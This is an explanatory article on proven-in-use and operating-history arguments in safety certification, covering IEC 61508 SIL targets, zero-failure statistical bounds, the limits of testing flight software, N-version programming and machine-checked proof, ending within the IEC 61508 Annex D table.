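# Operating-history credit and proven-in-use arguments in safety certification

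## What operating history is and how it is turned into a failure rate

In safety engineering, an item's operating history is the record of how long, where and in which version it has run, and of any failures in that time. A proven-in-use argument is a claim that this history shows the item to be safe enough for a stated new use. Suppliers make such arguments for valves, sensors, car components and operating systems, usually to an independent assessor who decides whether the item may perform a safety function. The International Electrotechnical Commission first published the general standard, IEC 61508, in 1998. It covers safety systems with electrical, electronic or programmable parts. Process plants, aircraft and cars have their own standards (IEC 61511, DO-178C and ISO 26262), with different conditions on operating history. Developers of AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task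 over many steps by using tools such as a terminal or a browser, also collect logs of past operation, but it is an open question whether those logs could serve the same purpose.

An assessor can draw on evidence about how engineers developed an item or how it has behaved since. Development evidence consists of specifications, reviews, analyses and test results, and it can be extensive. DO-178C, for example, has 71 objectives for software at Level A, its most demanding level (*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, 2014). IEC 61508 labels the development route 1S and the proven-in-use route 2S. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* says 2S is for an item whose makers did not follow the standard but whose users have long experience with the item.

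The second route appeals to someone with a finished product because nobody can easily go back and develop the product differently. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, give three typical cases: a commercial off-the-shelf component that a buyer wants to use for safety, a product certified under a different standard, and a product certified for a lower level of integrity than the new use demands. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe a client who has a real-time operating system with logs of about 100 million failure-free hours and hopes to get a certificate by putting that number into a formula. They warn that this generally does not work. The formula is simple, but the conditions for using it are difficult to meet.

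### Faults, failures and safety integrity levels

A fault is a defect in a design or component that can lead to a failure when conditions trigger it. A failure is an event in which the item does not do what it should. A latent fault, which nothing has yet triggered and nobody has noticed, can remain in a product for years while the product's record shows no failures.

IEC 61508 distinguishes random hardware failures, which result from degradation and occur at unpredictable times, from systematic failures, which follow deterministically from a cause such as a design mistake. Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the procedures can eliminate a systematic failure. The boundary is not perfectly clear, and Morgan (2018) objected in *Systematic and random error in systems* that the definition of random hardware failure looks incomplete, citing stray photons that change a bit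 in memory. Software failures, however, are all systematic, because code does not degrade and a program that fails on a given input in a given state will fail whenever the same input and state recur, until someone removes the fault.

Engineers express the reliability of a safety function in one of two ways, depending on how often it has to act. If it acts only occasionally, they use the probability of failure on demand, where a demand is an occasion that requires the function to act, such as an emergency shutdown. If it acts often or all the time, they use the frequency of dangerous failures per hour. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) sets the boundary at an average of one demand per year. A function with fewer demands is in low-demand mode, and one with that many or more is in high-demand mode. A function that runs as part of normal operation is in continuous mode.

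IEC 61508 ties both measures to four safety integrity levels (SILs). A SIL applies to a particular safety function and also determines how strict the design and development requirements are.

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
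| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

Even the loosest hourly rate, 10⁻⁵, allows only one dangerous failure in about 11 years of uninterrupted operation, and 10⁻⁸ allows one in about 11,000 years. According to Lundteigen, some industries exclude SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic, while railway signalling relies on it.

### Why deterministic software can have a failure probability

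Software behaves identically whenever the circumstances are identical, so it may seem odd to give it a failure probability. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, think it is a mistake. They argue that software does not fatigue as metal does, so a program's reliability is either 1 or 0.

The usual reply is that deterministic behaviour can still be unpredictable. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, give the example of a pseudo-random number generator, which returns the same number for the same prompt but whose output nobody can in practice foresee without running it. For safety software the main source of uncertainty is outside the code. Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, picture all the inputs a program might ever receive as a space, in which the inputs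 that cause failure form regions. Nobody knows where those regions lie or which inputs the program will receive next. The operational profile, meaning the kinds of input and condition a system meets in use and how often it meets each, assigns a probability to every point in the space. The program's probability of failure is the total probability of the failure regions.

Suppose a controller mishandles one combination of sensor readings, and that combination occurs once in 10,000 demands at a certain plant. The controller's probability of failure on demand there is 10⁻⁴. At a second plant, where the combination occurs once in 100 demands, the same code has a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻². A software failure rate therefore depends on both the program and the environment it runs in.

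### The Bernoulli and Poisson models

To estimate a failure probability or rate from an operating record, statisticians need a model of how failures occur. For separate demands they use the Bernoulli process, the model of repeated coin tosses. Each demand ends in success or failure, the probability of failure *p* is the same every time, and no outcome depends on earlier ones. The average number of demands up to and including the first failure is then 1/*p*. For continuous operation they use the Poisson process, in which failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour and the numbers of failures in non-overlapping periods are independent. The average time to the next failure is then 1/λ, however long the item has already run.

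Schäbe and Braband use a limit theorem to show that the combined failures from a program's many possible faults approach a Poisson process, whatever pattern each fault follows separately. This holds if each fault rarely causes a failure, the faults act independently, the outside influence that triggers them is random and does not drift over time, and the system restarts and carries on after a failure.

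These assumptions can easily fail. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program with a counter that wraps round to zero on the 65,536th execution and causes a wrong output. After 65,535 successes, the next execution is certain to fail. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that such executions were never Bernoulli trials, because each starts with the counter value left by the one before. His example of a system that does fit the model is a device that shuts down a nuclear reactor and resets all its memory after each command, so that every demand starts from the same state. Ladkin and Littlewood show that a temperature monitor which stores recent readings also fits if the analyst treats the whole sequence of readings as one input.

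The two sides largely agree on the mathematics but disagree about how much real software meets the assumptions. A protection system that resets after every demand is a good candidate, unlike an operating system that runs for months. Whoever makes a proven-in-use claim must show that the item meets the assumptions.

### From a clean record to a bound

If an item has met *n* demands without a failure, we can ask how large *p*, its probability of failure per demand, could be before such a record would be surprising. This is more useful than dividing failures by demands, which gives an estimate of zero that is not credible.

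If the chance of failure on one demand is *p*, the chance of success is 1 − *p*. Because the demands are independent, these chances multiply, and the probability of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The analyst chooses a confidence level *C*, say 95%, and looks for the value of *p* at which a clean record would have a probability of only 1 − *C*, or 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − *C*

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln(1 − *C*). For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

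*n* ≈ −ln(1 − *C*) / *p*

The natural logarithms of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.30 are −3.00, −4.61 and −1.20. An analyst therefore needs about 3.0/*p* failure-free demands at 95% confidence, 4.6/*p* at 99% and 1.2/*p* at 70%. In continuous time the probability of no failure in *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*), and the same steps give *t* = 3.0/λ at 95%. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour at that confidence takes 30 million failure-free hours, or about 3,400 years of operation, summed across all units. The strictest levels require so many failure-free demands or hours that testing or operation alone can rarely supply them.

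A record with failures in it can still support a bound, provided the item stays unchanged. The analyst now looks for the rate at which *f* or fewer failures would have a probability of 1 − *C*. The answer comes from the chi-squared distribution, a standard curve for which statisticians have published tables:

λ = χ²(*C*; 2*f* + 2) / 2*t*

Here χ²(*C*; 2*f* + 2) is the value below which a proportion *C* of the distribution lies, with 2*f* + 2 "degrees of freedom" (the number that fixes the curve's shape). At 95% with no failures, this value is 5.99, and half of it is the 3.0 derived earlier. One failure raises the requirement to 4.74/λ, and two raise it to 6.30/λ. The same multipliers apply to demands when *p* is small. Analog Devices mentions that some engineers refuse to use the formula this way for systematic failures and would instead fix the fault and restart the count from zero.

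A small example shows how the figures behave. Imagine 300 identical shutdown controllers that run for ten years, each meeting a demand every two years on average, with 1,500 demands in all and no failures. At 95% confidence the bound on *p* is 3.0/1,500, or 0.002, which lies in the SIL 2 band. At 99% it is 0.0031, still SIL 2. At 70%, the level that ISO 26262 uses, it is 0.0008, which lies in the SIL 3 band, though not a single fact about the controllers has changed. Had one of the 1,500 demands ended in failure, the 95% bound would be 0.0032. (IEC 61508's own table is stricter than this calculation, because its authors worked from the lower edge of each band.)

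### What the confidence level means

A confidence level describes the procedure. If analysts applied the 95% method to many items that fitted the model, at least 95% of their bounds would be true. In the example, an item with a *p* of exactly 0.002 would have about a 5% chance of completing 1,500 demands without failure. So either *p* is below 0.002, or the controllers had at most about a 5% chance of achieving their failure-free record.

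Strictly, saying that there is a 95% probability that *p* is below 0.002 also requires a prior, a description of what the assessor believed before seeing the record, though Ladkin and Littlewood gloss 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim holds. Strigini and Littlewood give the formulas. If the assessor initially considers every value of *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely, the clean record leads to almost exactly the same figure. But that prior gives even odds that the controller fails on more than half of its demands, which is implausible for a product on sale, and a different prior would produce a different answer. Some engineers use the 50% bound as a best estimate, but PTC's *Zero Failure Calculations* similarly points out that the analyst has merely picked a rate that would produce zero failures half the time.

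The 95% also does not cover doubt about the model. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that cannot handle 29 February and that runs perfectly from 1 March 2016 to 28 February 2020, a total of 35,040 hours. The 95% bound from so short a record is about 9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, too weak even for SIL 1, although Daniels and Tudor suppose that an observer would by then have high confidence in the program. Ladkin makes the more basic objection that the date is an input to this program and the record contains no leap day. More hours without a leap day would have tightened the bound but not made it more accurate.

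### Five conditions on the record

The formulas apply to a new use only if the operating history meets five conditions, though authors divide these up differently.

1. Same version. The failure regions belong to one particular design. Schäbe and Braband hold that after a bug fix the component usually counts as a different one, since a repair can also introduce new faults.

2. Same operational profile. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the future inputs must have a distribution identical to the past ones, whereas Schäbe and Braband accept similar environments and assumptions that hold approximately. The shutdown controllers show why the stricter view has force. If just 1% of future demands are of a kind absent from the record, the item might fail on all of them, and the bound rises from 0.002 to about 0.012, outside SIL 2. The relevant conditions can also be ones that nobody thought of as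 inputs. Ladkin and Littlewood recount an assessment in which the developer had assured the assessors that the software did not depend on GPS; they switched on a GPS jammer, and it soon stopped working.

3. Complete failure records. Redundant equipment can hide a failure, and users may restart a machine after a glitch and tell nobody. Strigini and Littlewood include a correction for imperfect detection, which for a clean record amounts to dividing the bound by the fraction of failures that observers would catch. If they would catch one in ten, the controllers' 0.002 becomes 0.02, and the claim drops to SIL 1. The correction is only as good as the estimate of that fraction.

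4. Honest count of exposure. Units that sit in a warehouse as spares gain no experience, and calendar time is not operating time. The record has to show when each unit was in service and, for a function that acts on demand, how many real demands it met.

5. Independent exposure. The formula treats each demand or hour as a fresh draw from the profile. A thousand units that receive the same input at the same moment supply something closer to one draw than to a thousand, and a million one-hour runs cannot reveal a fault that needs two hours to appear.

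## Flight control software and the limits of testing

An operating record can meet all five conditions and still be far too short to support the claim. Civil aviation is the usual example. Under US guidance for transport aircraft, catastrophic failure conditions should occur fewer than 10⁻⁹ times per flight hour, or less than once in about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

The number looks absurd for a single aircraft because regulators have to consider whole fleets. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a system that just met the requirement would have about a 0.1 chance of causing at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. (This assumes about nine hours of flying a day.) An airliner also has many critical systems. If it had 100 that each just met the requirement, about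 ten catastrophic failures would be expected over the fleet's lifetime.

The guidance leaves software faults out of the numerical requirement. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, set no figure for the probability of remaining software errors because its committee examined ways to estimate it and found none that it could trust at the necessary level. Littlewood and Strigini object that if the 10⁻⁹ requirement comes from an analysis of risk to the aircraft, it has to cover every cause of failure, including design faults.

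### A test that takes a million years

In the same year two engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long a direct test would take. Their target is a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the failure rate is constant, the mean time to failure has to be

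μ = 10 / (−ln(1 − 10⁻⁹)) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours

Testers who run *n* copies at once, and replace any copy that fails, wait μ/*n* hours on average for the first failure.

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli say that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant system. Stopping at the first failure also makes the test unreliable. Suppose testers want to distinguish a system with a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours from one that is ten times worse, and accept a 5% chance of rejecting the good one. If they stop at the first failure, they will pass the worse system more than half the time. To reduce that to about 1%, they must wait for a third failure, which takes 342 years with 10,000 copies. The zero-failure formula requires no less testing,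 since 95% confidence would take 3 × 10¹⁰ failure-free hours.

### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by a different method. They ask how likely a program is to run for another *t* hours if it has already run for *t*₀ hours without failure. The answer depends partly on what the assessor believed about the failure rate λ beforehand, and they describe that belief with a gamma distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, *a* and *b*. Very roughly, it is the belief of someone who has already seen *a* failures in *b* hours. A further *t*₀ hours without failure change *b* to *b* + *t*₀ and leave *a* as it was. Averaging the survival probability e^(−λ*t*) over the updated belief gives

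P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = ((*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*))^*a*

If an assessor considers every value of λ equally likely, then *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and the formula reduces to *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). When *t* equals *t*₀ this is one half, so a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failure has an even chance of running for *t*₀ more. Supporting a claim that its median time to failure is 10⁹ hours therefore takes 10⁹ hours of operation without failure. For the chance of failure on the next 10-hour flight to be 10⁻⁹, the program must already have run for about 10¹⁰ hours without failure, which matches Butler and Finelli's figure.

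Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that nobody really considers every failure rate equally likely, so they also try stronger prior beliefs. Their example requires a median time to failure of a million hours, meaning a 50% chance of surviving that long, but the test lasts only a thousand hours. An assessor whose prior belief has *a* = 0.11 and *b* = 837.2 can conclude after the test that the program meets the requirement, but already gave it a 46% chance of surviving a million hours before the test. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 332,333, the initial chance is 49.9% and the test raises it only to 50%, so in both cases the conclusion depends almost entirely on what the assessor believed beforehand.

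The shape of the prior belief matters more than these two cases suggest. An assessor whose prior has *b* = 1 and *a* = 0.1003 gives the program about one chance in five of failing within ten hours and one in four of lasting a million. A thousand hours without failure rule out most of the bad possibilities and raise the 25% to 50%. But this assessor had already given an untested program one chance in four of running for 114 years. Strong prior evidence can change the result, but it has to come from a source other than the test.

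### Debugging records

Testing a program usually produces a history of failures and repairs, which analysts try to use in reliability growth models. They record the time between successive failures, fit a curve to the improvement, and extrapolate to the latest version. This method uses the whole test history, whereas the zero-failure formula uses only the running time since the last repair.

Butler and Finelli applied the idea to six programs from an earlier experiment. In program A1, the probability of failure per input was 0.98 after the programmers had removed one bug and 0.00077 after they had removed six. On the fitted curve, each removal divides the failure probability by about four. If a flight control system processes ten inputs per second, a total failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours allows only 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. According to the curve, A1 would reach that level after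 23 removals. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so at ten inputs per second it would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the wait ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that a curve fitted to a few early bugs (six for A1) stays accurate for about eleven more orders of magnitude.

The same problem appears at much lower levels of reliability. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from the debugging of a command and control system:

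| Failures so far | Total test time (seconds) | Estimated mean time to next failure (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 80 | 20,567 | 490 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

After 40 failures, the testers had spent 22 times the current mean time to failure on testing, and after 130, about 70 times. The ratio rose because faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. Those that remain take longer to find, and repairing each one improves reliability less. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each appear only once in about 5,000 years of running. A system with a thousand such faults would still fail about once in five years, and each repair would reduce the failure rate by only a thousandth.

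Littlewood thinks a more serious difficulty for safety software, whatever the target, is that the latest repair may have introduced a new fault. There is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the program, and the earlier failures contain no information about it. He advises treating the repaired program as a new one and counting only the failure-free operation since the repair, so the even-chance rule applies again.

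### Several versions and a vote

Hardware engineers get very low failure rates from ordinary components by running several in parallel. N-version programming is an attempt to do the same with software. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a voter takes the majority answer.

Suppose each of three versions fails on one execution in a million (*p* = 10⁻⁶). If they fail independently, the probability that at least two fail together is about 3*p*², or 3 × 10⁻¹². At one execution per second, this gives about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, and testers could check each version in a reasonable time. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 10⁻².

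Testers cannot confirm by experiment that the software versions in a voted system fail independently. The system fails at least as often as any two versions fail together, so the probability of each joint failure must be no larger than the target for the whole system. Measuring a probability that small takes as long as testing the system directly. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail with probability 10⁻⁵ in an hour. If the versions failed independently, the probability that a given pair would fail together in an hour would be about 10⁻¹⁰. If the true probability were 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher, testers who ran the system for 100 years would still have a better than 90% chance of seeing no joint failure.

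Experiments have found that separately written versions of a program do not fail independently. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a missile-launch decision program, each by a different programmer, on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of programmers. They accepted 48 versions, written in three programming languages by agents from several companies. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of the million inputs, where independence predicted about 115. Many of the faulty versions made the same geometrical mistake of computing the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that encloses them.

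Shared mistakes are only part of the explanation. Some inputs are harder than others, and this alone makes failures coincide. Suppose two versions each fail on one input in 1,000. If all inputs are equally hard and the versions fail independently, both fail on one input in a million. Now suppose all the failures fall among the hardest 1% of inputs, and each version fails on a tenth of those, still independently of the other. Each version's overall failure rate is unchanged, but both now fail on one input in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

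Voting still reduces failures. When Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from their 48 versions, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single versions to 131 for groups. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad version that accounted for more than half of single-version failures. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their members failed on the same ones. An assessor can therefore expect some benefit from several versions but cannot calculate it by multiplying failure rates. Even a more favourable experiment would not justify doing so for aircraft, because programs that fail often enough to provide data have failure rates far above 10⁻⁹. Butler and Finelli conclude that such experiments can refute independence at that level but never establish it.

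### Good process and freedom from faults

The strong prior belief might come from the way engineers developed the program. Littlewood and Strigini consider a method that has produced *n* products, all successful. An assessor who started with no opinion about the method should give the next product a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of succeeding. Ten successes give 92%, and it takes 98 to reach 99%. A product counts as a success only if it achieved ultra-high reliability, which nobody could have known without a very long record for that product. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) similarly concludes that better process can lead to better software, but that the correlation is too weak to serve as evidence of dependability.

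*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* suggests that development evidence is better used to support a probability that the program has no faults, since reviews and analyses look for faults. A program without faults never fails, however long it runs. If an assessor could justify 99% confidence that flight software is fault-free, there would be at most a 1% chance that it ever caused a failure in the life of the fleet, which is better than the 10% that the 10⁻⁹ requirement allows. The assessor would not need to estimate a tiny failure rate. Certifiers will also want some assurance about the remaining 1% of cases, in which every aircraft would carry the same fault. One way to provide it is to add operating experience using conservative Bayesian inference, which gives the worst conclusion consistent with an assessor's justified beliefs.

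### Does machine-checked proof change the picture?

Mathematical proof is the most direct way to argue that a program is free of some kinds of fault. Littlewood and Strigini had doubts about it in 1993 because people and proof tools make errors, and because a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. They thought proof might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but wrote that it could not yet do so for any. Seven years later Littlewood still saw strict limits on the size and complexity of the programs that automated methods could handle.

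Those limits have eased considerably. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI model Claude, in a project with the verification firm Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. This kind of work used to take experts years. Because a computer checks the proofs, errors in the reasoning are also much less of a concern than they were in 1993.

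EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that programs built from the libraries exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs cover inputs under 64 megabytes and a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification and the choice of model. Flight control software could be proved free of crashes and still command the wrong elevator angle. The 1993 view is therefore out of date on what engineers can feasibly prove, but its warning about the gap between the specification and the world still applies. A proof can rule out whole classes of failure, but the assessor still needs other evidence about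 the rest.

### Systems that can be tested

Butler and Finelli's argument depends on the high input rate of real-time control systems. They keep the target failure probability at 10⁻⁹ for ten hours, assume that each test takes a tenth of a second, and vary how often the system receives an input. The expected test time is 1.14 million years at ten inputs per second, 32 years at one per hour, and 16 days at one per month. It falls because the system receives fewer inputs in ten hours, so each one can have a higher probability of failure. They warn against too much optimism, because slower systems usually take longer to process each input and somebody has to check every answer. They also regard such systems as outside the scope of their paper, since a flight control system needs about ten inputs per second and its designers can do little to change that.

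Many safety functions act rarely, and many have moderate reliability targets. Claiming a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand at 99% confidence requires about 46,000 failure-free demands. Littlewood reports that engineers ran a test of that size on the software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time of the 1993 paper, a safety case could not claim a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ for such software, so plant designers had to add other protection if they needed greater reliability.

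Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers should quantify software reliability whenever they can, even roughly. He imagines a system that fails if component C fails, or if software A and its mechanical backup B both fail. B has a failure rate of 10⁻² and C of 10⁻⁵. Analysts commonly give the software an implausibly low figure, such as 10⁻³¹, which leads them to focus on improving C. If they can justify only 10⁻² for the software, A and B together contribute 10⁻⁴, ten times as much as C, so they should focus on A and B instead.

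Ashmore also shows that some programs are small enough for testers to try every input. Three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags have about 134 million combinations, which a 32-core computer could test in under four hours at the speed he measured. Where testing every input is impossible, he expects that testers could still easily run the millions of tests needed to support a claim of 10⁻⁶ per demand for many embedded programs. He accepts that real-time software is different because it would need millions of hours of testing rather than millions of tests.

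### Combining the evidence

Safety cases rarely depend on a single kind of evidence. Littlewood and Strigini agree that a good process and a long test without failures together justify more confidence than either alone, but they do not expect a dramatic improvement. If neither kind of evidence is strong, the first gives the assessor only modest confidence to bring to the second. It is also hard to tell how much the two overlap, because a program that analysts found easy to check might have passed its tests anyway.

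The shutdown software at Sizewell B was originally required to have a probability of failure of no more than 10⁻⁴ per demand. Before the plant was licensed, the assessors had evidence from the development process, from extensive testing that did not reproduce the operational profile, and from a very large analysis of the code. Littlewood reports a consensus that this evidence supported only 10⁻³. When engineers re-examined the plant's safety case, they found that 10⁻³ was enough.

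The plant's design points to a more promising combination. The software, about 100,000 lines of code, has a much simpler hard-wired system behind it. Littlewood supposes that testing supports a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ for a complex primary system, and that analysis supports a 99% probability that a simple secondary system has no design faults at all. He makes the pessimistic assumption that a faulty secondary system would fail on exactly the demands that defeat the primary one. If the primary system's failures are independent of whether the secondary system is faulty, then

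P(both fail) ≤ 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶

Showing this by testing alone would take 4.6 million demands. The calculation assumes independence, but Littlewood finds this assumption more plausible than the one used in N-version programming, because the assessor does not have to believe that two programs are likely to fail on different inputs. Proofs that take less work should make the argument easier to use, since it depends on strong evidence about a simple component.

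### The argument after 20 years

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their earlier paper and found its basic message still valid. Some requirements had become harder to meet. For example, the protection system for a proposed British reactor needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per demand, compared with 10⁻⁷ for the protection system at Sizewell B, which includes more than software.

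They did concede that cheaper computers had made much more testing possible. If 10,000 processors each simulated flight a thousand times faster than real time, they would cover 10¹⁰ hours in about six weeks. Doubts would remain about whether the simulator reproduced the operational profile, including its rarest conditions, and whether the program that judges the answers was right.

Littlewood and Strigini also corrected the common misreading that their work set a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ on what anyone can claim for software. They call it absurd to apply one figure to both a reactor trip program of a few lines and a national air traffic control system. If they rewrote the paper, they would say more about confidence in claims and about the probability that a program is perfect.

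Their argument had attracted two groups of supporters with opposite aims. Some engineers wanted to give up probabilities for design faults altogether. Others said that since nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, DO-178B was right to certify software without trying. The second group can cite the good safety records of civil aircraft, which Littlewood agreed in 2000 had vindicated the claims made before the aircraft entered service. But that confirmation came only after the aircraft had carried passengers for years. Littlewood and Strigini wanted the industry to collect data on which development practices lead to fewer failures, and on how often a proved property turns out to be false. In 2011 they found that the industry had collected very little of this data.

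## Proven in use under IEC 61508

IEC 61508 includes a table that converts failure-free running time into a safety integrity level. The highest level, SIL 4, requires three billion hours at 95% confidence. Very few suppliers could show that much, but many have a shorter record and want some credit for it, which the standard allows under conditions that matter at least as much as the hours.

### Routes for existing software

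The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, divides a safety system into elements, such as a sensor, a circuit board or a piece of software. Clause 7.4.2.12 of Part 3, which covers software, sets out three alternative routes for a supplier to reuse existing software in a safety function.

Route 3S is an alternative to development to the standard (Route 1S) and proven in use (Route 2S). It assesses existing software that was not developed to the standard. The supplier must write a specification for the new application, as precise as the standard would require for new software, and document the design. The route also requires evidence of systematic testing and review, and an analysis of the credible ways the software could fail. The first edition had a forerunner of this route. It let suppliers use previously developed software without historical data if they relied on analysis and testing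 instead, according to the IEC explanation reproduced in Omron's *Can an E/E/PE safety-related system contain hardware and/or software that was not*.

A safety function with a SIL has a numerical reliability target, and any software in the function inherits a target from it. Ladkin and Littlewood find it odd that Route 1S recommends development methods for the software but does not require anyone to demonstrate that the software meets its target. They know of very few cases in which a supplier has demonstrated this adequately to an assessor, though they think it should be routine. A supplier on Route 2S therefore faces a numerical test that a supplier on Route 1S can avoid.

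The S in these labels stands for systematic, because the routes deal with design faults. Part 2 has a separate pair of routes for random hardware failures. On Route 1H, engineers analyse how each part can fail and how many of the dangerous failures the system would detect. On Route 2H, they rely on failure data from the field. The trade blog Cristal Standards (2026) recommends 1H for new designs and digital electronics, and 2H for mature designs with a long history. It also cites the proven-in-use clause under Route 2H, which blurs the difference between random hardware failures and design faults. For example, a valve maker may have excellent field data on broken springs but know very little about faults in the valve's firmware.

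### The conditions in clause 7.4.10

For Route 2S, Part 3 refers to clause 7.4.10 of Part 2. The element must have a clearly restricted and specified function, and the evidence must come from one specific configuration of the element. The supplier must show that the previous conditions of use were the same as the new ones or sufficiently close, and that the dangerous failure rate in previous use stayed within the target. Conditions of use include anything that might trigger a design fault, such as the environment, operating modes, connections to other systems and operator behaviour.

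If the old and new conditions differ at all, clause 7.4.10.3 requires an impact analysis, which combines analytical methods with testing. Analog Devices complains that the clause contains no guidance on which differences have an impact, and suggests looking at the temperature range, clock speed, power supply and spread of input values. Suppose a controller has read its sensor once a second for years, and the new plant needs ten readings a second. Engineers would identify faults that the faster rate could expose, such as a buffer filling before the program empties it or a calculation not finishing in time, and then test those cases at the new rate. The method relies on someone noticing the difference, so it gives little protection against unknown dependencies.

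The supplier writes a justification that covers the element's suitability for the new application, the comparison between old and new use, and the statistics. Under the first edition, assessors had to consider how complex and novel the subsystem was, how much it contributed to reducing risk, and what would happen if it failed. The 2010 clause also requires evidence that functions outside the claim cannot interfere with those inside it, which the supplier can provide by disabling or omitting the functions outside the claim. Route 2S excuses only development that has already taken place, and any later change to the element must follow the standard's normal modification procedure.

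The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) describes the records a user must have to meet the requirements. These include a formal system for collecting failure data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones, each device's hours in use, its firmware revisions, and evidence of how the manufacturer manages quality and configuration. The association, a British industry body, calls the requirements very demanding and advises users to read the clauses closely before choosing this approach.

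### A separate specification for software

The reference to Part 2 is awkward because Part 2 excludes software from its scope. By 2013 the German committee responsible for Part 3 was working on new proven-in-use conditions for software. Ladkin announced this in a mailing-list message quoted in Loebl's reply, *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW* (2013). Ladkin thought the 2010 conditions were too lax and had written a paper on the problems they could cause.

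Three years later, the IEC set new conditions in *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), better known as IEC TS 61508-3-1. It is a technical specification, which the IEC publishes when a subject is still developing or a full standard lacks support. It applies only to SIL 1 and SIL 2, and the IEC intended it to replace the Route 2S text in a future edition of Part 3.

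Under the specification, the supplier needs a description of the software that meets Part 3's requirements for a safety specification and also describes the previous use. A commercial product may have no such document, and a long log does not replace it. The claim must also concern a function at the level of that description, such as "close the valve when the pressure exceeds the limit", rather than a construct in the programming language.

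The IEC also sets conditions on the historical data, but warns that meeting them does not make software deterministic. Hidden internal states can affect how the software executes even when the required combination of conditions is the same, so a further clause restricts its use. The IEC adds that a proven-in-use claim could be difficult for software with analogue inputs or a clock signal, presumably because such inputs rarely repeat exactly.

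### The table in Annex D

Annex D of Part 7 contains the statistics. It is guidance and not a requirement, and the IEC says that only people competent in statistical analysis should use it. The table gives the number of failure-free demands or hours for each level:

| SIL | Demands, 95% confidence | Demands, 99% confidence | Hours, 95% confidence | Hours, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 × 10⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁵ | 3 × 10⁹ | 4.6 × 10⁹ |
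| 3 | 3 × 10⁴ | 4.6 × 10⁴ | 3 × 10⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁸ |
| 2 | 3 × 10³ | 4.6 × 10³ | 3 × 10⁷ | 4.6 × 10⁷ |
| 1 | 3 × 10² | 4.6 × 10² | 3 × 10⁶ | 4.6 × 10⁶ |

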